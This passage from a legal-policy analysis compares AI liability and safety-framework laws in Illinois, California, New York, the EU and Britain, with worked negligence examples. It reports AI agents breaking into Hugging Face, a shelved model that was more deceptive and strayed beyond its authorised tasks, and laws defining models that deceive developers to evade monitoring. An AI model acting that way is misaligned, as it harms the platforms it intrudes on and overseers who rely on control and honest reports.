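Section 10(c) would have required a developer using the federal route to file a "certification" with the attorney general, which was the developer's own statement rather than an outside auditor's finding. A false statement would have violated the Act, but the bill set no penalty. Section 25 would also have deemed a developer compliant if it followed another state's substantially similar framework, and the section would have made the Act stop applying once overlapping federal requirements existed.

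### Who supported the bill and what happened to it

OpenAI backed SB 3444 in spring 2026. The company argued that the approach focused on serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, and warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault does not typically matter when a highly dangerous activity causes harm, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set "the bar very low". It is unsettled whether courts would treat AI development as such an activity, but the bill would also have excluded liability for ordinary negligence. Gabriel Weil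 of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour and had been "silent" on it when testifying for the bill. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported the statement and noted that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI's explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The protocol and the transparency report were conditions of the immunity, and the bill created no separate duty to publish either, so without the safe harbour it would have required almost nothing.

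After extending the committee deadline several times, the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's official record of the bill, still listed that as the last action in mid-June. Legislators could in principle revive the bill before their term ends in January 2027. But in July the governor signed a different law, which requires annual independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A congressional proposal would do the opposite of SB 3444 and make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

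### The case for trading certification for protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, makes a more careful argument for legal protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He accepts that developers should be liable for accidents on their premises and for a model that escapes during testing and defrauds people, but he objects to holding them liable in negligence when customers misuse their models.

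Part of Ball's case for immunity is that negligence law leaves developers uncertain about what is required of them. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first real standards, in an order that depends on which accidents happen to reach court. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, adds that the technology may have changed so much by the time of a verdict that other companies learn little from it. This uncertainty is a real problem, but immunity is not the only remedy. An approved code would also tell developers in advance what to do, and a court could still consider dangers that the code left out.

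Ball also compares AI with the telephone network and the electricity supply. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines. He argues that intelligence lies behind everything people do, so a developer could foresee almost any misuse and might be liable for all of it.

But foreseeing a misuse does not make a developer negligent if it took reasonable precautions. Ball's worry is stronger if juries confuse foreseeing misuse with negligence after a disaster. As he acknowledges, the comparison with utilities also has a weakness, because many of these protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America.

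His third argument is that litigation compensates people inefficiently. Victims receive roughly half of what American defendants pay in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme. But that programme gives injured people another source of compensation, whereas SB 3444 would have taken away their claims without providing one.

Ball's alternative would work as follows:

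1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that set safety standards for AI developers.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which audits it every year and certifies that it meets the standards.
3. The certified developer is protected from all tort liability for other people's misuse of its models.
4. It loses that protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws it for failing to comply.
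5. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that has been negligent, which ends the protection of every developer that body certified.

This would give developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny without a law compelling them to. The developer would choose who wrote the criteria, whereas under SB 3444 it would have written them itself. Ball expects the private bodies to compete on cost, among other things, which gives them a reason to be lenient. His main answer is the threat that everyone would lose protection at once. That might work, although a commission could hesitate to punish careful companies for a careless one's failure. Revocation would also not help people already injured unless it applied to past harm.

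Legislators have begun to try parts of this model. Connecticut's General Assembly passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot programme in which independent organisations would assess AI systems, according to Transformer.

The United States has had a broader scheme for anti-terrorism products since 2002. Under the SAFETY Act, a seller submits its product to the Department of Homeland Security, and approval limits the seller's liability after a terrorist attack. At the highest level of approval, courts presume that the seller has a complete defence unless claimants show fraud or wilful misconduct in the application. As with Riegel's catheter, the company supplies the specification and a public agency reviews it.

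After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel where the gunman stayed, sued more than 1,000 victims for a declaration that it was not liable. It argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor held an approval under the Act. MGM later agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, so no court decided whether the argument was right.

Ball suggests weaker versions of his scheme. Full protection could apply only to smaller harms, such as incidents causing less than $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care above that level. SB 3444, by contrast, protected developers only when the harm was enormous. Under a presumption, the families in the earlier example could still win by proving that a reasonable developer would have added the filter, even if the private body's standards did not require it. Ball accepts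 that some developers might decline to take part if certification offered only a presumption.

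## Laws that hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks

The stalled Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given developers immunity for following a protocol they had written themselves. Three American states have passed laws that require large developers to follow their own protocols, without offering immunity. The European Union also expects developers to write a protocol, but it separately requires them to reduce risk.

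Under all four laws, the developer chooses its own thresholds. The laws differ in who checks the developer's work and in the possible penalties for a breach.

| Law | Main duty applies from | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The Attorney General, relying on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
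| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | An independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duty on a "large frontier developer", which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the dangers of using a model inside the company. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous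 calendar year.

One of the ten is the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute sets no level for these thresholds. The framework must also describe the developer's approach to safeguards, but the safeguards do not have to reduce the risk to any particular level.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A framework can therefore omit a danger that would kill ten people at a time. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

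The developer in the earlier example found its model below its own "High" level and released it without a cheap filter. It complied with SB 53 if it ran the tests its framework promised and reported them honestly. It would have broken the law if the model had reached "High" and the developer had left out safeguards the framework required at that level.

A large developer faces a penalty for four kinds of breach:

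- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was. For the smallest company covered, a $1 million penalty is less than 18 hours of revenue. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so a breach that affected several models could lead to a larger penalty.

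Nobody routinely inspects developers. The Attorney General can read the report that each developer must publish when it releases a model, and developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also send that office summaries of any assessments of the risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

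Employees may be the best source of information. The Act protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they tell the Attorney General, with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Because these are separate grounds, an employee can report a danger even if the company has followed its framework. The Attorney General could not then seek a penalty for breach of the framework, but could consider whether the company had broken another law.

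Making the framework enforceable also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to make it vague. They have more reason to do so than with a company safety manual, because breaking the framework is itself a violation of the law.

Vague wording also carries some risk for the developer. A court applying OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, for example, might ask whether the safeguards were sufficient, rather than whether OpenAI thought so. The court would then be judging the level of care itself. Lawyers can reduce the developer's risk by specifying who in the company decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

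### The due-care finding and the savings clause

In section 1 of SB 53, the legislature found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding records why lawmakers acted and is not binding, though a binding rule in the same words would come close to a general duty. The legislature left it out of the chapter that contains developers' duties, and carelessness is not among the breaches that carry a penalty.

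Courts sometimes use findings to interpret an ambiguous provision, and section 5(b) requires them to read the Act liberally in line with its purposes. That would help the Attorney General in a dispute about what the framework duty covers, but it would not let a court add a duty of care that the operative sections leave out.

The finding could still help an injured person who sues for negligence. The developer's compliance with SB 53 would be weak evidence of reasonable care, because the legislature did not weigh any particular safeguard and stated that safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

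Under Section 5(c), the savings clause, the Act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other law, and the Act neither relieves anyone of those other duties nor limits existing rights or remedies. The families of people killed with a model's help could therefore still sue for negligence, and the developer could not argue in its defense that SB 53 was the only law it had to obey.

The clause preserves existing claims but creates no new ones, so the families would still have to prove every element of negligence, including that the developer owed them a duty of care. Federal law could still preempt those claims, and under section 5(e) it could preempt the Act as well. The Act displaces local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not impose a stricter duty.

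Two lawsuits from November 2026 show how much other law still applies to AI developers. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a case alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) connects the case to OpenAI's AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

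California's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a much older claim than those in SB 53, and it does not depend on what a developer promised in its framework. A court can also order a defendant to end the nuisance, while SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only a financial penalty when a developer breaches its framework.

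SB 53's duty to report critical incidents might not have covered the break-in. An incident that injures nobody and does not result from a catastrophic risk counts as critical only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

In the other case, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a general California statute on business practices. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

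California courts have allowed private plaintiffs to sue under the unfair competition law over breaches of statutes that give them no right to sue, provided the plaintiffs lost money or property. A private plaintiff might therefore try to enforce a developer's safety framework this way. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty in SB 53, but the statute does not expressly exclude such a suit.

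### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law and removed its ban on deploying certain dangerous models.

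The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats most of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the finding about due care. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York has firmer grounds for rejecting a vague framework, because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

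A bigger difference is that New York will have a specialist office. Large developers must pay the office's running costs and file a disclosure statement with it that identifies their owners and contact people. The office can make rules to implement the Act and require developers to report or publish more, including by sending it their frameworks.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, and it is broad with respect to information. But the Act sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a rule that imposed one would be hard to defend as implementing the Act. The office will probably be able to find out much more about developers' thresholds than California can, but it probably won't be able to replace them.

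Section 1424 of the RAISE Act is a savings clause in almost the same words as California's. Section 1427 says that the Act gives no private right of action. Together, they mean that an injured person cannot sue for a breach of the Act but can still sue for negligence. Section 1427 also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, such as a criminal who misused its model, was responsible for the harm.

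### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework duty and its main innovation, a compulsory annual audit, begin a year later. Neither California nor New York requires an equivalent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an outside auditor with access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes.

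The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains the framework duty. The report must describe material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

This resembles an ISO 45001 audit in that an outsider compares an organisation's conduct with criteria that the organisation largely chose. An auditor who examined the release of the model without the filter would check that the developer had run its tests and applied its "High" threshold correctly. The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the threshold was too high. The recommendations it provides for also concern how the developer can better ensure compliance, so an auditor who doubted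 the threshold would have to volunteer that opinion.

The Illinois audit is tougher than certification in other ways. It is compulsory, and it produces a public report instead of a certificate. The report goes to an official who can seek penalties for any breach it reveals, and an injured person's lawyers could also read it. But the Act creates no accreditation body to supervise the auditors, and the auditors issue no certificate that they could suspend. A poor report does not in itself stop a developer from releasing a model.

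The Act entitles the Attorney General only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer can redact it to protect trade secrets, among other things, and the Attorney General would probably need other legal powers to see what was removed.

Illinois also lets federal law substitute more fully for its own. In California and New York, a developer that follows a suitable federal rule can satisfy the state's duty to report incidents. In Illinois, such a developer can be "deemed in compliance with this Act", which covers the whole Act, to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. The federal rule must require a substantially equivalent or stricter audit. Section 30, the savings clause, would still preserve claims under other law, since the developer would be deemed to have complied only with this Act.

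Illinois, like New York, rules out private suits under its Act. The Illinois Act contains no finding about due care. Such a finding would not have imposed a duty, but it would have given Illinois claimants a useful passage to quote.

### Europe's separate duty to reduce risk

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough that their harms could spread widely across the EU. These providers must test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Unlike the American duties, this duty does not refer to anything the developer has written, such as a safety framework.

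However, Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough, and it has no equivalent of the British test of gross disproportion. A provider may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies publish a suitable standard. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

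The safety chapter of the code, published in July 2025, leaves most of the judgement to the developer. Under Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory decides whether a model is safe enough as follows:

1. For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
2. It explains how using the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable.
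3. It applies them with a safety margin, to allow for errors such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict or withdraw it.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies therefore have to decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before a release is imminent. A company can still revise the tiers, but it has to explain why.

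Unlike the state laws, the code requires a signatory to justify its criteria as well as describe them. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, it must report in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. At least once a year after that, it must assess whether the framework is adequate, separately from whether it has followed the framework.

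Following the code does not establish that a developer has met its legal duties, unlike following one of Ofcom's codes for online platforms. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could accept that a developer had applied its own tiers faithfully and still find them too lax to satisfy Article 55. A future European standard would give developers more protection, since following it would create a presumption of conformity on the points it covers.

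The AI Office has been able to act on such a finding since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

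The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The delays that Yicai lists concern rules for high-risk AI systems, which now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The powers over general-purpose models, a different category, took effect on schedule.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. It is less clear whether the Office can challenge developers' judgements. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the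 Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

A small team may find it much easier to check that a developer followed its framework than to prove that a threshold was wrong. If so, European enforcement could come to resemble the Illinois audit, even though Article 55 allows for more.

The AI Act provides no compensation. People injured in Europe would have to claim under liability law, where following the code would not automatically protect a developer.

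### How developers can loosen a framework

The three state laws let a developer change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of them forbids changes that weaken the framework.

A developer whose model exceeded a threshold could therefore try to raise the threshold, release the model and publish the change up to 30 days later. The Attorney General could reply that the published version remained binding until the developer replaced it. The wording supports either view, although the Attorney General's better fits a law intended to increase transparency.

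Developers had loosened their frameworks before any of these laws took effect. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to a competitor's release. The following month, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its stricter security measures had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied those measures to.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Its original policy had committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. TIME reported that the new version dropped that commitment and promised more transparency about risk instead. Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful competitors continued would not make the world safer. SB 53 required Anthropic only to publish the change and justify it.

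There is a good case for letting developers revise their frameworks. The early frameworks were guesses about technology that did not yet exist, and some of their commitments may have been impractical or aimed at the wrong danger. If the law made every promise permanent, careful developers would promise less. The weakness of the state laws is that they treat relaxing a commitment the same as improving it, as long as the developer gives a reason.

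The European code is stricter. An updated framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", and the developer must keep a changelog of how and why the framework changed. If a developer relaxed its framework without justification, the AI Office could treat this as a failure to follow the code, or as evidence that the developer no longer met Article 55.

### How far developers keep to their own standards

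In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any breach, Fortune reported. It considered the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

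The allegation remains unproven, but it shows one difficulty in enforcing safety frameworks. The company that wrote the rule is also the best source of evidence about what the rule was meant to say. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 does not require this for frameworks, though its instruction to read the Act liberally might lead a court in the same direction.

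Developers do sometimes hold back a product that fails their own standards. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

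This is good evidence that self-set standards can be expensive for the company that sets them, but weaker evidence that the law makes them so. If the standard was part of OpenAI's published framework, releasing the model could have breached SB 53. If it was only an internal standard, OpenAI was legally free to waive it. Delaying an important model probably costs far more than $1 million, so the penalty alone is unlikely to explain the decision. OpenAI may have been more concerned about its reputation, other legal claims or the danger itself.

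METR's October 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report shows what an outside examination can add by looking beyond compliance. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

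METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An auditor under the Illinois law could know all this and still find that Anthropic had substantially complied. Unless Anthropic's framework promised a particular quality of evidence, the auditor would mainly check that the company had made the assessment it promised and published the required summary. The AI Office could use METR's criticisms more directly, because Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate the risk, whatever its framework promises.

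## Applying existing safety and negligence law to an AI developer

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply specifically to AI developers. Most older safety law does not mention AI, so a court would first have to decide whether it covers a developer.

Suppose a company trains a frontier model at its laboratory in London and sells access to it worldwide. Its safety framework sets a "High" level for help with chemical weapons, and the company's tests correctly put the model below that level. Its engineers have built a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry requests and would cost £500,000 a year to run. The framework requires no filter below "High", so the company releases the model without one. A paying user then makes a poison gas with the model's help and kills 12 people on a train.

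The company has kept every promise in its framework, and twelve deaths are too few to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Any legal claim would have to rest on a more general duty.

### Whether section 3 covers the release of a model

Section 3 of the 1974 Act protects the public from the way an employer runs its business, or "undertaking", but no British court appears to have applied it to an AI developer. Such a case would raise some points that are settled and others that are open to argument.

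| Question | Settled | Open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an undertaking? | It can be any employer's activity, not just industrial work. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under section 3 over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man | Whether it includes what a customer does with the company's product |
| Whom does the duty protect? | Anyone outside the company's employment whom its business may affect | Whether that includes the victims of a customer's crime |
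| Must there be an injury? | No, exposure to a material risk is enough | How likely misuse must be before the risk is material |
| Where does it apply? | In Great Britain and to some offshore work | Whether it reaches a foreign company that serves British users from servers abroad |

The prosecutor would have a good argument that releasing the model was part of the undertaking. Training, testing and selling access to models is the company's whole business. The company also runs the model on its own computers, so it was still providing the service when the poisoner asked for help, unlike a shop that has sold a kitchen knife. The argument would be weaker if the company had published the model for anyone to download, because its activity might then have ended at publication.

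The company's best reply is that the poisoner exposed the passengers to the gas, and that section 3 covers only risks from the company's own conduct. It could add that Parliament passed a separate law in 2025 requiring venues to prepare for terrorist attacks, which suggests that lawmakers did not think the 1974 Act dealt adequately with other people's violence. The prosecutor could answer that Parliament often adds a detailed duty to a general one. A court could reasonably decide either way.

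If the court held that section 3 applied, the company would have to prove that using the filter was not reasonably practicable. Suppose its risk team had estimated a 1-in-50 chance each year that someone would kill about 12 people with the unfiltered model's help, and thought the filter would prevent half of such attacks. The filter would prevent 0.02 × 12 × 0.5 = 0.12 deaths a year on average. At £2.4 million for each death prevented, the figure used in the factory example, that is worth £288,000 a year.

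The filter costs about 1.7 times that. With a disproportion factor of 2, the lowest figure usually quoted for risks to the public, the company would have to accept a cost of up to £576,000, so it should have used the filter. But if the true chance of an attack were 1 in 100, that limit would fall to £288,000 and the company would not have to use the filter. With a factor of 10, it would have to use the filter in both cases. The calculation doesn't use the company's "High" threshold.

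The company could also count the revenue it would lose if the filter blocked legitimate chemists, but not the wider loss to chemistry, because only the company's own sacrifices count.

### Who would prosecute

The passengers' families could not start this case on their own. In England and Wales, a prosecution under the Act must be brought by an inspector or have the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, so much would depend on whether HSE thought the matter fell within its remit.

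In its statement on AI, HSE says it regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces it oversees, and AI in the design, manufacture and supply of products for use at work. It adds a third category, "where AI impacts on HSE's role to protect people and places", which is wide enough to include a poisoning on a train. But HSE does not mention the training or release of general-purpose models.

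HSE also states that the 1974 Act applies "regardless of the technology being used" and that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. Both principles would help a prosecutor, although HSE stated them when explaining how employers should manage AI at work. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. Its view of its remit affects which cases it brings, but a court would interpret section 3 for itself.

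### Whether a model is an "article for use at work"

Section 6 of the Act requires anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work" to make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, test it and supply information about using it safely.

A member of the House of Lords asked the government whether section 6 covers AI that controls physical things, helps to design articles or supports human decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions replied that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software", without distinguishing between the three uses. The member addressed the question to "Her Majesty's Government", so the reply predates September 2022 and the release of ChatGPT.

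The reply is the government's opinion, and courts need not follow it. The Act defines an article for use at work as "plant" designed for people to use at work, or a component of such plant, and plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances. Software that steers a warehouse robot easily fits this definition as a component of a machine. A chatbot on a web page might count as equipment, but that stretches the word. Its use at home would not exclude it, because the definition covers plant that is only partly for use at work.

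Section 6 would probably not apply to the poisoning case even if the model were an article. The duty is to make an article safe while someone at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it, and the poisoner was not at work. It would fit much better if a technician at a chemical plant had asked the model how to clean a tank and died after following its answer.

In that case the company would also have to defend its testing. According to the Department for Work and Pensions, the Act does not specify any testing regime, and suppliers must develop tests "sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe". So the company could choose its own tests, but a court would decide whether they were sufficient.

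### The New South Wales duty on digital work systems

New South Wales has written AI into its workplace safety law. The amending Act received assent on 18 February 2026 and defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", according to the state regulator's summary, SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*.

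The Act makes clear that a business's existing duty to its workers includes protecting them from risks arising from its use of such systems. Where a system allocates work, a new section 21A requires the business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation does not endanger workers' health and safety. The version that the lower house passed, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), also required the business to consider the risks of unreasonable workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance and unlawful discrimination.

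Union officials with an entry permit who suspect a breach will be able to require reasonable help to inspect a system, after giving at least 48 hours' notice. The main duties were not yet in force in mid-2026. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, they cannot start until at least a month after the regulator publishes guidelines on this inspection power.

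These new duties require a business that uses AI to protect its workers. They would not apply to a developer whose customer poisoned strangers. But they show that a legislature can extend a general duty to AI without defining dangerous capabilities or accepting a developer's thresholds.

### Whether the developer owes strangers a duty of care

The families could sue the company for negligence. The company would probably argue that it owed the passengers no duty of care because none of them was its customer and the poisoner acted deliberately.

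American law is fairly favourable to the families on this point. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. In one of their examples, a company releases a model without careful evaluation or reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to make a destructive computer worm. They think it plausible that the company would be liable. The company in the poisoning case did evaluate its model, so the families would have to base their claim on the missing filter.

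Courts in different states have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement about AI. Courts could also hold developers liable regardless of fault by treating AI development as a highly dangerous activity, but that category is small and courts rarely add to it.

In California, a defendant that helped create a danger owes the ordinary duty of care. A defendant that only failed to protect people from someone else usually owes no duty, unless it had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. The families would therefore argue that the company created a danger by selling an unfiltered model, while the company would argue that it merely failed to stop a criminal.

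Lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada raise a similar issue. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI deactivated the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another.

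OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims on 7 December 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog that summarises a TechCrunch report, the company argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court recognised that duty in 1976. Even if OpenAI wins on this point, the poisoning case would be different, because the families there object to the service's design, not to a failure to call the police. The Tumbler Ridge claimants also allege that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to obtain, which OpenAI disputes.

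The families would have a harder case under English law. In a 1993 case, a bus company left a minibus unlocked in a lay-by with the key in the ignition. Someone stole it and killed a cyclist, and the Court of Appeal held that the company owed her no duty. English judges make exceptions, for example when a defendant negligently creates a source of danger that it should expect others to set off. The families would argue that an unfiltered model is such a source. That argument is reasonable, but no English court appears to have accepted it for AI.

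### What the developer's own evaluations would prove

As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, American courts now tend to treat a third party's misuse as breaking the chain of responsibility only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. A company that names chemical weapons as a risk in its own framework would therefore struggle to argue that a chemical attack was unforeseeable.

A developer may have a better argument against liability if a model acting on an innocent request devised the harmful plan itself. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn that such autonomy can obscure whether the harm was foreseeable and how a human decision led to it. They propose that courts use a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the developer's standard of care. Under this proposal, which is not existing law, a missing filter would count against the developer even if nobody had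 predicted the particular crime.

The company's evaluation report could be the families' best evidence on breach. Suppose it records that the model, although below "High", helped beginners past two steps where they normally fail, and that the testers recommended the filter. In England, the company would then look like an employer that knows more than average about a risk and must therefore take more than average precautions. It would be in a worse position than Courtaulds in the noise case, because it set its own limit, whereas Courtaulds relied on an official one.

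An American jury could consider the report as evidence, like Wal-Mart's manual, but not as the standard of care. The jury might still agree with the company that the risk was too small to justify the filter.

The Tumbler Ridge claimants rely on evidence of this kind. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the flagged conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI has called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denies that public relations played any part in the decision. No court has ruled on the dispute.

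OpenAI accepts that it considered alerting the police, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that it had not, Newsday reported. The company says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", a criterion it set itself. If the court finds that OpenAI owed a duty, a jury could decide that a reasonable company would have reported a threat that was credible but not yet imminent.

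A developer might test less or write less down to avoid creating evidence like this. It could also have its lawyers commission the tests and claim that the results are privileged, although privilege does not usually protect the underlying facts. Testing less would not excuse the developer for missing risks it ought to have known about, and if it had promised the tests in its framework, it could also face a penalty under SB 53.

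### Causation and access to the evidence

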